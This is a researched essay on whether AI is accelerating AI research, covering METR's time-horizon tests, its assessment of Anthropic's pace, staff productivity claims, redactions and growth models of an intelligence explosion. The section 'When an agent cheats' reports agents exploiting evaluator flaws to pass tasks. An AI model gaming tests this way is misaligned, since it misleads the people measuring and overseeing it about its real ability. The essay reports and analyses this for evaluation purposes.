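
OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Those figures imply a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, far below the 12 hours METR estimated for a model released eight months earlier. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

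Naam seems right that the horizon can't be read directly as a length of real work. It's less clear that the gap is growing, because people give agents harder jobs as the agents get better, which holds the success rate down. Even so, in OpenAI's own figures, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October.

### When an agent cheats

Agents sometimes cheat on METR's tasks, as some of the self-editing coding agents did on theirs. METR looks for cheating with automatic searches and human reviewers, then has to decide how to count it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, and over 270 hours if it counts as success. At the historical rate of progress, going from 11 to 270 hours would take more than two and a half years.

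The curve is very sensitive to results on the longest tasks, which helps explain the wide range. Suppose an agent completes 45% of the 16-hour tasks honestly and passes another 40% by cheating. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the formula above gives a horizon of 12 hours if only the honest successes count, and 177 hours if the passes from cheating count too. No task in this example is close to 177 hours long, so the higher figure depends entirely on extending the curve.

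Counting a run in which the agent cheated as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, since the agent might have been able to do the task properly. Counting it as a success is worse, because that assumes it could have. The test can be repeated after fixing the flaw the agent exploited, but a capable agent may find another, and checking long pieces of work takes experts a lot of time.

Cheating could do more lasting harm in a loop that also trained models, because later models might learn from what the cheating versions had done.

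Random noise can also make an evaluator fail, even when nobody cheats. It produced the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on the speedrun. If each timing has a random error of about 1%, the best of 100 changes that have no effect will look about 2.5% faster on average, which is more than Claude Opus 4.8's real gain. An agent that tries many ideas therefore has to retest its best ones to check that the gains are real.

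### Does the gap in judgement still hold?

Agents have done best on optimization tasks with a fixed goal and easily checked results, and worst when they had to decide what was worth finding out. METR tested this distinction with newer models in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence on how well public models do work that could speed up AI research. These capabilities "are getting harder to measure", according to the rest of the title.

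METR's update to its time horizon plot adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

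Both changes make testing harder. To time one person on a 40-hour task, METR has to pay for a week of work, and it has to time several people to get a reliable figure. Three people on each of 20 such tasks would work 2,400 hours in total, which would cost $360,000 at the hourly rate METR assumed for the speedrun. Open-ended tasks also need experts to grade every answer, and the experts may disagree.

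The agents' failure to design evaluations is the more important result for RSI, because agents that can't design a useful evaluator still depend on people for that step. But METR's staff may have high standards, and the result would be more informative if we knew what share of human proposals they would accept.

A plausible reason for the gap is how developers train models. They rely partly on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Newsroom America notes that this works well for code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

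Some evidence from real work casts doubt on the idea that agents can do all the engineering in AI research and lack only good ideas. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Writing that code is engineering, and it should be easier to check than most research. But it may require knowing a large and complicated set of existing programs, which a self-contained test doesn't require.

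iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of OpenAI's report, says people came up with most of the main ideas behind the company's recent models. But some specialists in initial training had developed solutions with an agent, and one credited it with important ideas. Another thought he was still better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

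As with program search, agents can make up for weaker judgement by testing more ideas, but only where each test is cheap. If one in five of a researcher's ideas works and only one in 50 of an agent's does, the agent needs 45 more experiments per success. At $10 each, those cost $450, which could easily be less than the researcher's wages, but at $100,000 each they cost $4.5 million.

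## What has been observed inside AI companies

How much AI speeds up the development of the largest models depends on how researchers use it inside the few companies that build them, so tests on small models can't establish it. Nearly all the evidence has come from those companies. The main exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the extra speed.

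If that's right, the feedback in recursive self-improvement is already operating at one company, with people still running the research.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff did the work between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their combined effort equaled that of about two and a half full-time people, and they interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They also studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for training, the number of staff, the code staff produced, and internal estimates of how much more efficient training had become. Two Anthropic researchers who specialize in measuring acceleration met with them often and helped collect the data.

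METR had far more access than outsiders usually get, but according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. In a few cases Anthropic also withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR therefore relied mostly on data that Anthropic had produced.

METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

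### The rate before and after October 2025

To compare rates of progress, METR used AECI as a single measure of each model's capability. AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI created to combine many benchmarks into one scale. The index assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, fitted so that the gap between them predicts the model's score as well as possible. It can therefore be used to compare models tested on different benchmarks, if enough of the benchmarks overlap.

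In its simplest form, the comparison means fitting one straight line to the models before October 2025 and a steeper one to the models after it:

$$C(t) = \begin{cases} C_0 + g\,(t - t_0) & \text{before } t_0 \\ C_0 + m\,g\,(t - t_0) & \text{after } t_0 \end{cases}$$

Here $C(t)$ is the index at time $t$, $t_0$ is October 2025, $C_0$ is the index at that date, $g$ is the earlier rate of gain, and $m$ is the acceleration. If $m$ is 1, the rate has not changed. METR estimates that $m$ is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index had been rising by 10 points a year, it would now be rising by 19. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's comparison that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

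METR's overall judgement is less precise than that interval. Most of the staff who worked on the project think Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Some of the team disagreed about how to read the evidence.

The finding is somewhat more convincing because METR had reasons to expect the opposite. Ideas for improving AI tend to get harder to find, and much of the past progress came from using more computing power. A large acceleration would therefore need an unusually large increase in something else, and METR says such an acceleration would have been surprising.

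METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade automatically. If models start improving twice as fast on these tasks, their usefulness for work with vaguer goals may not grow twice as fast. The index also has no natural unit, so nobody can tell whether a 10-point gain now represents the same amount of progress as it did in 2024.

### Reasons to doubt the 1.9

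The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts for noise in the data but assumes that the rest of the analysis is right. When METR varied the analysis, its estimates of the speedup in Anthropic's progress ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any speedup, to 2.9. The interval therefore understates how much the choice of method matters.

METR's estimate depends partly on which models it includes, and it falls from 1.9 to 1.4 with models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were. Part of the apparent acceleration would then be its scores catching up with its models' ability, and 1.9 would be too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Other companies' scores would then exaggerate their progress, and 1.4 would be a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

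Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimizes more heavily for its internal benchmarks and so gets a higher index than independent tests would give it. Outsiders can't easily rule out either possibility, because the scores for the newest models come from Anthropic itself.

The benchmarks are also becoming less useful as models approach the maximum score. On a 200-question test, going from 98% to 99% means getting two more questions right, so a couple of badly written questions could hide a real improvement or create a false one. This makes it harder to tell whether progress has accelerated, because that depends on the newest models, which score closest to the maximum.

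METR also worries that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. That would inflate the measured acceleration, which is the recent rate of progress divided by the earlier rate. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year in that period and by 19 points a year since, the acceleration would be 1.9. If the earlier rate had been a more typical 12 points a year, the acceleration would be about 1.6.

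The estimate may also be too low, because some of the growth rates METR saw had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

### One jump or a faster rate?

Anthropic's own earlier estimates were lower. In September 2026 it released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and risks. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, the card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, raised the figure to 1.7. METR said its own figure was higher because it had data on newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

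A few extra models could make this much difference because Claude Mythos Preview was far above the previous trend when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. With only the public models, you could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump and then gone back to its old pace. For example, if a company that usually gains 1 point a month makes a single jump of 6 extra points, it gains 18 points that year and appears to be improving 1.5 times as fast. If it then returns to its old pace and gains 12 points the next year, its average over the two years is only 1.25 times the old rate, whereas a lasting acceleration would keep the average up.

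Only models from after the jump can distinguish the two explanations. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. thezvi argues that a single jump no longer fits the data once these models are included, though three models from about four months are few for establishing a long-term rate.

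Forecasting AI Futures suggests that the jump may have occurred simply because Mythos Preview was a larger model trained with more computing power than the trend would predict, and that progress could slow down again once computing power returned to trend. METR had access to Anthropic's figures for training compute and says it is confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the acceleration. This is probably METR's most useful contribution, because outsiders had no reliable figures to settle the question.

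### How much of the acceleration came from AI

Even with computing power excluded, there are several possible causes. Anthropic may have hired more researchers, had better ideas, or used methods that take a long time to produce results. METR couldn't compare Anthropic with an identical company that didn't use AI, so it had to judge from interviews, surveys and internal data.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the present acceleration, perhaps about 80%. At 80%, if the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase; if it has risen only to 1.3, AI supplied 0.24. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025. AI's share therefore seems to have grown over the year, so a single percentage for the whole period would be misleading.

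Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting them, not by doing whole projects alone, so the pace can apparently double without an AI that can set its own direction. Bot Mutiny summarizes METR as finding that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon. This finding fits the tests in which agents did all the engineering but made little progress on the research question.

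METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration, such as a shortage of computing power, data or ideas, and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. After eleven weeks it understood them only partially, so one could easily turn out to be more important than it looked.

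### The evidence Anthropic withheld

The public can check very little of the reasoning behind the 80% or the search for bottlenecks. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms have improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say only that the redactions existed and that its conclusions depended on the redacted material.

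According to METR, Anthropic said that it was cutting confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made a similar argument in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what caused the speedup would show other companies how to go faster. He may be right, but this means that the best evidence about recursive self-improvement may stay secret because it would also be useful to competitors.

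thezvi reads the published report as the part of the case that METR was allowed to make, with a stronger case behind it. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have looked at the same data and reached a different figure. METR accepts that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

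METR also depends on Anthropic's goodwill, and it acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and making models safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about that division.

### Code as a measure of progress

Anthropic's most widely quoted figure is that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, or accepted into its shared programs. Tom's Hardware notes that this figure, like the others Anthropic published with it, is self-reported and unaudited. Even an exact figure would be a poor measure of the pace of research, because every line of the merged version counts as Claude's even if a person decided what to build, described it in detail and rejected three bad attempts.

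The share of code written by AI also depends heavily on which code you count. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* called the forecast "very wrong", citing estimates that AI wrote about 40% of all code and only 20% to 25% of code that reached production. Claude had produced those estimates from industry surveys. Anthropic reached 80% less than a year later partly because its staff are unusually eager users of their own product.

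The amount of code is a little more informative than the share. Anthropic says its engineers merged 8 times as many lines of code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did a few years earlier. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold increase in lines of code might mean for research. Assuming each line is as good and concise as one from before 2025, he concluded that, under every standard economic model he used, coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree.

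The disagreement is easier to follow with one of the usual models, in which output is proportional to

$$C^{a} N^{1-a},$$

where $C$ is the amount of code, $N$ is everything else that researchers contribute, and $a$ is the relative importance of code. If $N$ stays the same, 8 times as much code multiplies output by $8^a$. That gives 2 if $a$ is one third and 2.8 if $a$ is one half. But suppose AI writes three lines where a person would have written one. The real increase in code is then only 2.7 times, and output rises by a factor of about 1.4 or 1.6. The conclusion depends heavily on how wordy the AI is, which lines of code can't tell you.

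### Asking the staff

Employees' own estimates are much higher than METR's. In informal Slack polls, staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Before that, an Anthropic system card gave a median productivity multiple of 2 and a mean above 3 for heavy users, according to *wunan's shortform* on LessWrong.

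These numbers probably reflect a real trend, since people who are careless in the same way each time would still notice a large change. As absolute figures they are hard to believe. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, a claim of 4 times means Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI if every technical employee worked four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. The post calls this very unlikely, and says that anyone who believed it should expect much more powerful AI radically sooner.

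According to Infobae, METR treats the polls as very weak evidence for two reasons. People answered them with little effort, and speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Someone who used to make one chart before a decision and now makes twelve is in a sense twelve times as productive, but the extra eleven charts may hardly affect the decision. A researcher may also write an experiment in a tenth of the time but still wait just as long for it to run.

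A 2025 experiment by METR gives another reason for caution. Its abstract, which appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, describes 16 experienced programmers who did 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24% and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but it made them take 19% longer.

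Experts did no better than the participants. Economists had predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

The experiment is weak evidence about Anthropic now, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old, and worked on large projects they already knew very well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents newer data on how AI "accelerates" developers, so the slowdown may not have lasted. People are probably still bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

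But misjudgement of that size can't fully explain the gap between 12 and 2. The programmers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their 12 times would be about 8. Most of the remaining gap must come from other causes, such as careless answers, extra work of little value, and delays that AI can't remove.

### Who still directs the research

How much of the research AI does would be a better measure than how much of the code it writes. Anthropic tried to measure this in September 2026 with its R&D Automation Index, which found that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude carried out the work under human supervision. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, so the index is partly Claude's assessment of its own work.

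The rise is very steep, but 26% implies only a limited speedup. Suppose the percentage reflects how long the work would take people, and that Claude's part needed no human time, even for supervision. People would still have to do the other 74%, so they would finish the work about 1.35 times as fast. To double their speed, AI would also have to speed up much of that 74%. This fits METR's finding that AI contributes mainly by assisting people.

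An August 2025 survey gives a rough idea of how much has changed since then. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, reports that the engineers could fully hand over up to 20% of their tasks to Claude, mainly the tedious ones. Those tasks don't amount to a fifth of the research, so this share of tasks can't be compared directly with a share of research.

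In September 2026, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction, and it says that people still set its research priorities. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of the company's four-to-eight-hour tasks, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful ones. If both figures apply to the same tasks, the agents completed fewer than one in five without help.

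Critics of the companies' claims can make a fairly strong case. People choose the goals, decide which experiments get a large share of the computing power, and judge whether the results mean anything. AI does more and more of the steps in between, but it could do nearly all of them without being able to decide what to study next. A company could also write eight times as much code, most of it for tools that have little effect on its models.

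This is a good argument against describing the present situation as an AI improving itself. It is weaker against the claim that progress has accelerated, because people who get their experiments written in an hour can test more of their ideas. METR's estimate also starts from how capable the resulting models are, rather than from counts of code or tasks, so work that has no effect on the models can't raise it.

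The critics' case would also weaken if humans were doing a smaller share of the work. Anthropic says that Claude succeeded on 76% of its hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. But even when a request is vague, a person has decided that the program is worth writing, and deciding which research is worth doing may be a different skill from coding.

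### What Anthropic's risk reports told the public

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it uses evidence like this to judge the danger. METR has reviewed the sections on automated research in two of them and found problems in both.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because later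 tests, and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key area of research, suggested that the model wasn't capable enough.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Outsiders therefore couldn't have done this review using only public information.

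By August, the question had become whether AI was making Anthropic's research twice as fast. The public report said that research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but also said that exceeding a factor of two overall seemed "plausible".

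METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since nobody can measure research speed to within 2%. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

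The August report compared research with what it would have been without AI, while METR's 1.9 compares progress since October 2025 with earlier progress, when researchers already had some help from AI. METR's figure also reflects causes other than AI. Because of these differences, the two numbers can be close without confirming each other.

Whether the figure is just under or just over two matters mainly because commitments depend on it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' assessment of October, saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible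 Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic's leaders don't dispute that AI is speeding up their work. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei wrote that AI does a growing share of the work of making its own successors, and he urged AI companies to make their models more capable less quickly. METR was in the middle of its assessment at the time, and it found that Anthropic was accelerating. McCandlish said in November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

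Anthropic's financial interests make its statements harder to interpret. It published its figures on code days after filing to go public, and when METR's report appeared, the company was planning to sell shares later in November, in what could be the largest offering ever. Investors may like evidence that a company is speeding up. But crossing a safety threshold early could bring new obligations and unwelcome attention, so Anthropic also has a reason to describe the speedup cautiously. The June figures and the August report differ in tone roughly as you would expect from these competing incentives.

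McCandlish said that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of the pace within weeks, including where it stands against the Responsible Scaling Policy. Separately from the eleven-week assessment, the company has also given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted content. METR still has no access to the models' architecture, so it may still find it hard to trace a gain to the design change that produced it.

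## Models of how far the feedback could accelerate

If the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled, as METR thinks likely, it could double again, stay where it is or fall back. The outcome depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than the remaining research gets harder. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identified the key issue as returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Economists have long studied a similar feedback, in which technology helps people invent more technology, and models of RSI usually start from their models.

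### Does each doubling take less time than the last?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, begin with a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. A common form of it is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta} L^{\lambda}.$$

Here $S$ is software efficiency, so if $S$ doubles, developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. The left side is the speed at which $S$ rises, and $L$ is the amount of research labour. The number $\lambda$ measures how much extra labour helps. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate each other's work. The number $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

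Dividing both sides by $S$ gives the growth rate, $L^{\lambda}/S^{\beta}$. If $\beta = 0.5$ and the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate halves when $S$ quadruples, so a company has to keep hiring to maintain the same growth rate.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that its labour rises in proportion to $S$, because better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. The growth rate becomes $S^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or equivalently if $r = \lambda/\beta$, the returns to research, is above 1. When research effort grows steadily, $r$ is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles.

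Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency has been tripling every year, which means it doubles about every 7.6 months. Starting from that pace, with $\beta$ at 0.5, a small change in $\lambda$ makes a large difference:

| | $\lambda = 0.6$, $r = 1.2$ | $\lambda = 0.4$, $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the one before | about 7% less time | about 7% more time |
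| First ten doublings | 4.7 years | 8.8 years |
| Next ten doublings | 2.4 years | 17.6 years |

When $r$ is 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into about 9.4 years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth of this kind, which reaches infinity in a finite time. Software can't actually become infinitely efficient, because that would mean training an AI model with no computation. Either $r$ must fall or something the growth model leaves out must slow the growth. The practical effect depends on how much efficiency improves before then. Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times as efficient.

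When $r$ is 0.8, progress never stops but keeps slowing down. A post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, describes a much slower case, in which the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence at time $T$ then grows like $T \log T$, so going from 100 to 1,000 units of time multiplies it by 15, compared with 10 if the machine's ability to improve itself stayed constant. The post calls it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like these, as chess does.

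The basic model also leaves out how long each round takes. A company has to train a model before it can use that model to develop the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that reaching infinity in a finite time is harder than recent models suggest, because the time per round has to shrink towards zero. Suppose every round takes three months, and successive rounds multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16. Efficiency rises 1,024-fold in a year. If the pattern continues, growth is faster than exponential, but efficiency is still finite on every date. Ord thinks people have neglected this kind of growth.

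### Estimates of r

When progress is steady, $r$ equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has tripled each year. They assume the same for software efficiency, which makes $r$ equal to 1, the border between progress speeding up and slowing down.

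Other estimates are above and below it. In one that they cite, which covers every stage of development, software efficiency rises tenfold a year, which would make $r$ about 2.1. In another, the efficiency of initial training for the largest models rises 2.5-fold a year, which would make $r$ about 0.8.

The data behind all these figures are poor. Researchers usually estimate software progress as the improvement left over after accounting for computing power, and outsiders are unsure how much computing power went into models after 2024. Headcounts include many people who do no research. Effort may also have grown faster recently. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share is now large, effort is growing by much more than threefold a year, and the same software progress implies a lower $r$.

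Some of the best-known estimates come from Forethought, a research nonprofit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson among the studies that found that past software progress doesn't accelerate without additional feedback. AI labour could supply that feedback. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports Davidson's estimate that capabilities could increase a thousandfold in a single year. It also mentions research, based on interviews with AI researchers, that put the possible acceleration at 2 to 20 times.

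A thousandfold leap is more than the field achieved in seven years on one simple measure. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of about 700. If the leap is in software efficiency, it would take 4.7 years in the table above, even with $r$ at 1.2. For it to take one year, progress would have to start nearly five times as fast as in the table.

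Davidson argues that such a jump could happen because AI could increase the supply of researchers very suddenly. He says that only "double digits" of top human researchers may be driving the biggest innovations, while a company could run thousands or millions of AI systems at that level. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, multiplying research labour by 13 would make progress nearly five times as fast. The size of this first jump can therefore matter more than whether $r$ is slightly above or below 1. The leap also requires that software could still improve a thousandfold, and nobody has measured how far it is from its limits.

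In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam doubts that many copies would help so much. He accepts that more agents can get through many problems faster, but in the experiments he reviews, the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly on harder problems and may stop altogether. This would make $\lambda$ very low for the kind of research that matters most. He concedes that he has less experimental data than he would like, and he extrapolates from it to a billion agents.

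### When research also needs computing power

An AI that does research still has to test its ideas, which takes computing power. By one estimate, about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other training that the public never used directly. If the number of AI researchers multiplied while the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

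We can represent this by replacing labour in the basic model with research effort $R$, which combines labour $L$ with the computing power for experiments, $E$:

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

The number $\rho$ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose both inputs start at 1 and only labour increases:

| Labour | Research effort if labour fully replaces experiments ($\rho = 1$) | If each matters equally ($\rho$ near 0) | If labour replaces them poorly ($\rho = -1$) |
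|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 5.5 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 times as much | about 500 times | 32 times | just under 2 times |

A company whose researchers can replace experiments with careful thought benefits enormously from AI labour. In the last column, research effort never doubles, however many AI researchers the company runs. The middle column uses a Cobb–Douglas function, in which effort is the square root of labour times computing power. If computing power stays fixed, the square root halves the effect of extra labour, so an $r$ of 1.2 becomes 0.6 and the feedback slows down.

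Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which column is closest to the truth. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of a formula like the one above. They reasoned that if companies switch heavily to chips when chips get cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, chips are probably a good replacement for researchers.

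Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and their co-authors consider the findings inconclusive. Four companies over ten years are a small sample. It is also unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If a useful experiment needs 1% of the computing power of the biggest training run, and that run becomes four times as large, a company with the same chips can do only a quarter as many useful experiments.

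In an online reply, Whitfill says the analysis covers what would happen once an AI can fully substitute for human researchers, given enough computing power to run it. He thinks substantial self-improvement might come earlier, from systems that can do only part of the work. The analysis therefore doesn't establish how much today's assistants can speed up research.

A direct experiment would give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

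### A threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know the whole formula for research effort by asking only how much the effort rises when AI gets a little better. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

$$r \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index. The 6.5 comes from how scores have risen with training compute, on the assumption that better software helps as much as more computing power does. A 1% gain in software efficiency then adds about 0.065 points. If $r$ is 1, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by at least 1% for the next gain to come faster. This works out at about 15% per point.

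To see how close AI is to that threshold, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period, and allow for a fourfold productivity gain by the end, the figure Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so they conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though the loops appear to be getting stronger.

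The 9% figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their productivity, and labour is only part of research effort. If labour counts for half, making researchers four times as productive only doubles research effort, and the figure falls to about 4%.

However, the 15% threshold is just as uncertain. If software efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold, $r$ is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. So the answer can change from no to yes even if AI is no more useful to researchers. An average since early 2025 could also be too low to reflect a recent rise, and only the gain from the latest models matters for whether progress is accelerating now.

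In a note published on 22 July 2026 (METR, 2026), Cunningham and Whitfill, who both work at METR, called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper's 15 September version came seven weeks before METR's report on Anthropic, so its calibration doesn't use the measured doubling.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

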